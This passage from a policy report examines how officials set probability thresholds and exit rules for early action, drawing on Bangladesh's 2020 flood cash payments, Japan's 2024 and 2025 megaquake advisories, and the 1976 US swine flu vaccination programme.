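A bigger limitation is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it cannot show how much less the same payment would have helped a week after the flood. Late aid cannot help families move animals or buy food before the water arrives, but some families may have acted because they took the payment as a warning. Among households paid on 14 July, those with more days before their local peak seemed to do slightly better on two measures. Neither result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

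### Acting in vain

Red Cross organisations call early action "acting in vain" when no disaster follows, and they count it as an expected expense. The German Red Cross argues that the benefits of early action will outweigh these losses over time. A comparison by the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre also includes the expense of acting in vain and of setting up the system. The cost-loss rule rests on the same reasoning, which holds only if the trigger probability is high enough for the action it starts.

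An agency can act on a lower flood probability when it gives cash because, as Pople and colleagues point out, poor families benefit from cash even if no flood comes. Suppose a payment costs $60 to deliver and does $90 worth of good just before a flood. If it did no good in a year without a flood, the agency would need a flood probability above 67% to justify paying. If it did $50 worth of good in such a year, any probability above 25% would be enough.

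A limited budget raises the probability required before acting. CERF guaranteed only one automatic payout in two years, so a false alarm might have used up money needed for a real flood.

Humanitarian planners can also include a stop mechanism, a rule for halting early action if a later forecast improves. The UN plan's second trigger had this effect. Until it fired, agencies could spend money only on preparations such as moving kits out of warehouses and checking payment accounts. If it had not fired by 31 October, they would have had to return any unspent money. Agencies waited for the later forecast before sending cash to households because nobody could recall it afterwards.

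The Red Crescent's separate flood plan shows why a second check is useful. According to Bangladesh Red Crescent's *Forecast based early action triggered in Bangladesh for Floods EAP2019BD02* (2020), a forecast on 24 June gave at least a 50% chance of a once-in-ten-years flow lasting three days. The river crossed the UN plan's activation level on 29 June but fell back after 39 hours. The UN plan required a longer flood, so its money was still available in July.

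The UN used a later version of the plan in July 2024, four days before another flood. ReliefWeb reports that this action covered more people than any earlier one of its kind before a fast-moving disaster.

### A one-week advisory in Japan

Great earthquakes strike repeatedly along the Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off Japan's Pacific coast. The last two came in 1944 and 1946, and in 2024 the government put the chance of another within 30 years at 70–80%. Nobody can predict the date, but one large earthquake makes another more likely for a while. In 1854, for example, two great earthquakes struck there about 32 hours apart.

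At 16:43 on 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off the southern island of Kyushu, at the western end of the trough. The Japan Meteorological Agency's expert panel met 47 minutes later. At 19:15 the agency issued the first advisory since the system began in 2019.

In the advisory, the Japan Meteorological Agency (2024) gave the earthquake's moment magnitude, a more careful measure of its size, as 7.0, exactly the minimum for issuing one. The panel had to establish how large the earthquake was and whether it was connected to the trough, but not agree on how much danger was acceptable. The trigger was therefore an observed event, and officials had made the forecast behind it when they chose the minimum magnitude.

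They based that forecast on 1,437 earthquakes of at least magnitude 7.0 worldwide between 1904 and 2014. In six cases, an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more followed in the same area within a week. One was Japan's magnitude 9.0 earthquake in 2011, which came two days after a smaller one. Six in 1,437 is about 0.4%, compared with about 0.1% for an ordinary week at the Nankai Trough.

With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15% to 0.9%. The world average may also be wrong for this area. Naoshi Hirata, chair of the government's Earthquake Research Committee, said the next day that earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 7.5 had struck there repeatedly and that this was one of them. He added that no data showed a change in how firmly the plates were locked together (Jiji Press, 2024).

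Japan cannot check the 0.4% figure from its own advisories. If it issued one every five years, it would wait more than 1,000 years on average for one to be followed by a great earthquake. The worldwide earthquake catalogue largely solves this problem by combining more than a century of records from many places, but forecasters of AI catastrophes have no comparable catalogue.

The government asked people to keep working and travelling, but to check their supplies, furniture and evacuation routes. It also asked them to spend a week sleeping ready to flee and keeping an emergency bag with them. A higher-level alert, which requires an earthquake of at least magnitude 8.0 on the plate boundary, asks people in places a tsunami would reach quickly to leave for a week. The estimated chance of another great earthquake within a week is then about 7%, so the more burdensome measure requires a much higher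 probability than the lower-level advisory.

### Why the advisory ended after a week

The government's call for special caution ended at 17:00 on 15 August. Under a rule that the Cabinet Office and Japan Meteorological Agency (2024) describe, such a call lasts until the first full hour after 168 hours. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2024) had detected no unusual change at the plate boundary, but it said the call ended because a week had passed. It reminded people that a great earthquake could still happen at any time.

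The worldwide data support this expiry date. A great earthquake came in the second week in only two of the 1,437 cases (0.14%), close to the ordinary weekly risk. For the higher alert, the figure is two in 103, or about 2%. That is five times the probability that justified the 2024 advisory, so a full return to normal after a week would make little sense. Residents would instead move down to the lower-level precautions, according to a Cabinet Office review (2024).

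An automatic expiry is easier to justify when officials know how quickly the danger fades. The 45- and 90-day limits in the July version of the FRONTIER Act are not based on similar data. They can still force a government to reconsider, but the danger may be just as great on the day an order expires.

### When people do more than officials ask

Hotel cancellations rose in several prefectures after the 2024 advisory, shoppers hoarded supplies, and some railways slowed or cancelled trains. Jiji Press (2024) reported that the government had not expected this. Some officials thought Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had added to the alarm by cancelling a foreign trip at the last minute.

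The Cabinet Office (2024) surveyed 571 municipalities and found that 30 had opened shelters, 37 had cancelled or postponed events, and only about a fifth had fully understood the advisory system beforehand. The city of Tokushima went ahead with its dance festival, which draws more than a million visits over five days, but added extra safety measures (Cabinet Office, 2025).

The Cabinet Office's review did not estimate the total economic cost. Much of it probably came from decisions that the government had not asked for, because the precautions it requested were cheap. If all the responses together cost ¥100 billion and the probability of a great earthquake was 0.4%, they would break even only if they could prevent ¥25 trillion of losses in such an earthquake. Closing a beach might be worthwhile because swimmers are exposed to a tsunami, but cancelling a hotel room on high ground probably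 is not.

The government mostly changed how it explains the system. It promised joint press conferences, clearer comparisons with the ordinary risk, and warnings against rumours and hoarding. In revised guidelines, the Cabinet Office (2025) asks authorities and businesses to balance safety against keeping the economy running. Some companies wanted more uniform rules because neighbouring towns had responded differently. The government still left many decisions to local bodies, and it postponed any change to the advisory's name or criteria to allow longer study.

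Japan has had a similar system for its northern Pacific coast since 2022. On 8 December 2025 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off Aomori, and the agency issued an advisory at 02:00 the next day. AFP's *Japan lifts megaquake advisory week after powerful tremor* (2025) put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or larger at 1%. Officials asked residents to sleep in their day clothes with helmets and shoes beside the bed, according to Newsday (2025). The advisory expired at the end of 15 December, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025).

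Strong earthquakes continued in the region in 2026. One off Iwate in June had a preliminary magnitude of 6.9, according to the Associated Press's *Powerful 6.9-magnitude earthquake strikes off northern Japan, meteorological agency says* (2026).

| | Bangladesh, July 2020 | Nankai Trough, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than a 50% chance of a severe flood to prepare; a forecast river level to pay | An earthquake of magnitude 7.0, implying about a 0.4% chance of a great one within a week |
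| Certifier | A Red Crescent-led team using two flood models | The Meteorological Agency, advised by its expert panel |
| Exit rule | Return unspent money if the second trigger has not fired by 31 October | Automatic expiry after a week |

Starting preparations in Bangladesh required a flood probability more than 100 times the earthquake probability behind Japan's advisory. Both choices can be reasonable, because the UN had a limited fund that it might be able to use only once, while Japan asked for inexpensive precautions against a far larger disaster.

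### Whether false alarms reduce trust

If the chance of a great earthquake after each Japanese advisory is 0.4%, about 249 of every 250 advisories will expire without one. It is hard to predict whether people will eventually ignore them, because research on false alarms has produced mixed results and much of it concerns American storms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share increased expected deaths by 12–29%. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But residents' perceived false alarm rates did not match the actual rates, so it is unclear how the effect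 works.

Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998) is more reassuring. They surveyed coastal residents in the Carolinas about two 1996 hurricanes and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated later.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the hazards. People can watch a hurricane approach and then change course, which makes an unnecessary evacuation easier to forgive, whereas they see nothing when an earthquake does not happen. However, Japan's advisories are much rarer than tornado warnings and call for less action than a hurricane evacuation. None of these studies tested a warning that states odds of one in several hundred.

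On 16 October 2026, Japan's Meteorological Agency mistakenly warned of strong shaking from a magnitude 9.9 earthquake because its system had misjudged a tremor's location and size. The agency cancelled the warning within minutes and apologised, but the mistake disrupted some train services, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The agency can fix a faulty system, but most advisories will pass without a great earthquake even if the agency's probabilities are correct. If people do not distinguish a technical error from an advisory that passes without a great earthquake, one such error could make them less willing to follow the next advisory.

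## The US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an influenza pandemic that never came. Unlike Japan's earthquake advisories, which expire after a week, the programme had no expiry date and no agreed condition for stopping. Officials suspended it after 11 weeks because of a side effect, not because they had concluded the forecast was wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decisions from files and interviews. It was written at the request of Joseph Califano, who had inherited the programme as health secretary.

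### From one army camp to the whole country

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began falling ill. Most of those with influenza had A/Victoria, the strain then circulating. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four recruits, one of whom had died after a night march. Doctors eventually confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected up to 500 recruits. Nobody found it spreading between people anywhere else.

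Americans under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. It also resembled the presumed cause of the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Leading experts assumed that a pandemic would follow any change this large in the virus's surface proteins, although they had seen very few such changes.

CDC's outside advisers on immunisation met on 10 March. Most later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued for a figure at the meeting. Few expected the virus to be as deadly as in 1918. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that CDC should plan how to give it, but left open whether to give it if the virus did not reappear.

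On 13 March, CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended vaccinating 213 million people in three months. He gave the government two weeks to decide, because manufacturers had to secure the eggs in which they grew the vaccine. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official replied that it was unknown. Mathews then wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus would kill a million Americans that year, although five days earlier most of the advisers had thought widespread swine flu unlikely.

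On 24 March President Ford asked a group of scientists whether anyone objected to a mass vaccination programme, and nobody did. That day he announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

### The liability law

By June the vaccine trials had shown that one dose worked for adults but not for children. One type of vaccine gave many children sore arms or fevers, and a single dose of the milder type did not protect them. Officials postponed vaccinating children, and by the time they settled on two doses of the milder type, they had enough for only one child in 12.

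The manufacturers then lost their insurance. In 1974 a court had upheld a $200,000 award against a vaccine maker for failing to warn a patient's family of a risk, although the company had put printed warnings in its cartons. Insurers worried more about the cost of fighting a huge number of baseless claims than about such awards. Without insurance, the manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine.

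On 19 July Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the probability was falling every week, but Neustadt and Fineberg observe that the official assessment could not reflect a fall because it treated the probability as unknown.

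Congress hesitated until early August, when a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Tests ruled out swine flu within days, but by then the bill was well advanced in Congress. Ford signed it on 12 August. Under the law, people who believed the vaccine had injured them would claim against the federal government, which could try to recover the money from others. The law took effect with the new fiscal year, so vaccination could not start before October.

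### Eleven weeks of vaccination

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died soon after visiting the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. CDC explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a vaccination. The agency had not prepared the public for such deaths, and polls showed that fewer people intended to be vaccinated. Weekly vaccinations still rose to 6.4 million in mid-November before falling to 2.3 million a month later.

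In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal condition in which paralysis spreads up the body. Several more reports followed, and a survey of neurologists in 11 states suggested that vaccination increased the risk. Officials could not yet state the size of that risk on a consent form, so they suspended the programme on 16 December. More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous influenza season. That autumn doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

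By January 1977, CDC's data suggested that vaccinated people were 11 times as likely as others to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome. About one in 105,000 vaccinated people developed it, and one in 2 million died from it. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would be followed by about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The first trials had about 3,000 volunteers, so they had about a 3% chance of including a case.

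The suspension also left people without protection against A/Victoria, the influenza that did arrive. Manufacturers had mixed swine flu vaccine into the civilian supply of A/Victoria vaccine, so officials could not withdraw one without the other. After A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, Califano released the mixed vaccine for people at high risk. The swine-flu-only vaccine stayed suspended, and the programme ended in March.

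### What the official study criticised

Neustadt and Fineberg wanted experts to give probabilities because numbers expose disagreement. If one adviser says 2% and another says 20%, each has to explain why. Sencer and Cooper thought figures would mislead laymen and were proud of refusing to give them. Some of the scientists involved did reluctantly estimate the probability and severity of an epidemic for a colleague's academic paper, but nobody used those estimates to make the decision.

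A numerical estimate of the risk might not have changed the decision in March. Mathews thought any probability above zero would force the government to act, because no politician could defend having ignored a warning of even 2% or 5%. An estimate would have been more useful in July, when Ford wanted to know what had changed.

The study also criticises Sencer for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. There was little time to secure eggs, which was a reason to order vaccine in March, but not to decide then whether to inject it. White House staff were reluctant to separate the two decisions. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make the president decide twice, and some aides feared that Sencer's memo would leak if Ford did less than it recommended.

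One adviser, the public health professor Russell Alexander, had tried to keep the decisions separate. At the March meeting he asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. He wrote to Sencer in April that vaccination need not go ahead without another outbreak, and that they could be cautious if none had occurred by September. His letter came close to setting an exit rule, since it gave a date and a test that anyone could check.

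Neustadt and Fineberg generalise Alexander's question. They advise officials to list their assumptions before acting, and to say what evidence would make them change course, when they would look at it, and what they would do instead. The programme had assumed that one dose would be enough for everyone and that no liability law would be necessary, and both assumptions had failed by the end of June.

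Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, recommended fixed points for formal review. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme in June, July and December. The study counters that a review achieves little if nobody wrote down the original assumptions, because the reviewers have nothing to compare the new evidence with.

### Making the vaccine first and deciding later

The study's alternative was to order the vaccine in March, prepare the clinics, and vaccinate only if a second outbreak reached a size agreed beforehand. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, argued in June for a similar plan, with local volunteers trained to vaccinate a whole area in a day or two. The flood planners in Bangladesh later separated preparation from payment in a similar way.

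| Date in 1976 | Already done | Still avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Nothing beyond investigation | The whole programme, but at the risk of having no vaccine by winter |
| 22 June | Money approved, vaccine in production, first trials complete | The liability law, bottling and every injection |
| 12 August | Liability law signed, about 125 million doses made in bulk | Most of the bottling and every injection |
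| 1 October | First bottled doses delivered | Every injection, and so every case of Guillain-Barré syndrome due to the vaccine |
| Mid-October | About 4 million people vaccinated | About nine in ten of the injections |
| 16 December | More than 40 million people vaccinated | Only further injections |

Stockpiling would have saved little money, since Sencer's budget allotted $100 million of its $134 million to the vaccine. Its main benefit would have been to avoid injecting people with a new vaccine before there was a disease to prevent. It would also have kept the choice to vaccinate open, since an injection can't be reversed. But a useful stockpile would have needed bottled vaccine and a liability law. If the vaccine had still been in bulk when an outbreak began, clinics would have waited weeks for their first doses.

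Some authorities did wait. New York City accepted federal money and made plans, but decided not to campaign aggressively until there were signs of a pandemic. It vaccinated about 10% of its adults, compared with about 80% in Delaware. Britain set up a programme for high-risk groups and created a small stockpile.

Ford's promise made it harder for the federal government to change its plans. The day after he signed the liability law, CDC halved the number of doses it guaranteed to buy and set a December deadline for deliveries. The manufacturers protested, Congress held a hearing, and Cooper extended the deadline so that there would be enough vaccine for every adult.

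### The case for the programme

Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the programme at CDC, later defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. In 1957 and 1968 the vaccine had come too late for most Americans, but in 1976 the country had a chance to be ready before winter. They also point out that several quiet months did not rule out a pandemic, because in 1918 widespread outbreaks began only in late summer, after a first outbreak in April.

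The main objection to stockpiling was that vaccination might take too long once a pandemic began. CDC staff estimated in June that vaccinating the country would take two to three months, and that a pandemic strain could spread widely in less than two. Each person would also need two weeks to develop immunity. Neustadt and Fineberg thought some of the staff's assumptions were too pessimistic, such as the assumption that clinics would close one day a week during an emergency. Sceptical state officials told them that the states could have finished vaccinating within two months.

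The programme's record supports CDC on this point. In its best reported week it vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that pace vaccinating 150 million would have taken 23 weeks. A visible outbreak would have brought more volunteers and made more people willing to be vaccinated, but a late start would probably still have left many people unprotected in the first wave. Alexander accepted some of that risk and expected vaccination to weaken later waves.

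Comparing deaths gives a rough estimate of how much a delay would have mattered. At the January 1977 rate, vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 100 deaths. Suppose a pandemic would kill 60,000 Americans, about as many as in 1957, and early vaccination would prevent 70% of those deaths, or 42,000. If a late start would prevent only half as many, starting early saves 21,000 more lives if there is a pandemic and causes 100 deaths if there is none. Starting early then leads to fewer expected deaths if the chance of a pandemic is above about 0.5%. If a late start would prevent 90% as many deaths as an early one, the threshold is about 2.3%.

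Even the advisers' lowest private estimate, 2%, would therefore have justified an early start in the first case but not in the second. The calculation leaves out paralysis and the damage to CDC's reputation, both of which favour waiting. A virus as deadly as the one in 1918 would favour starting early. Nobody could have made this calculation in March, because nobody knew how often the vaccine would cause Guillain-Barré syndrome.

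The advisers estimated the chance of a pandemic at 2–20%, so the fact that none came does not show that the decision was wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that the government could reasonably start making vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus, but object to injecting it without stronger evidence. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin vaccinating based on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves "serious question and debate".

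The decision was hardest to defend by 1 October, when nearly eight months had passed without a second outbreak and officials could still have avoided every injection. In both versions of the calculation, waiting would have been better if the chance of a pandemic had fallen to 0.2%, and starting would have been better if it was still 5%. Officials began vaccinating without asking for a new estimate of that chance.
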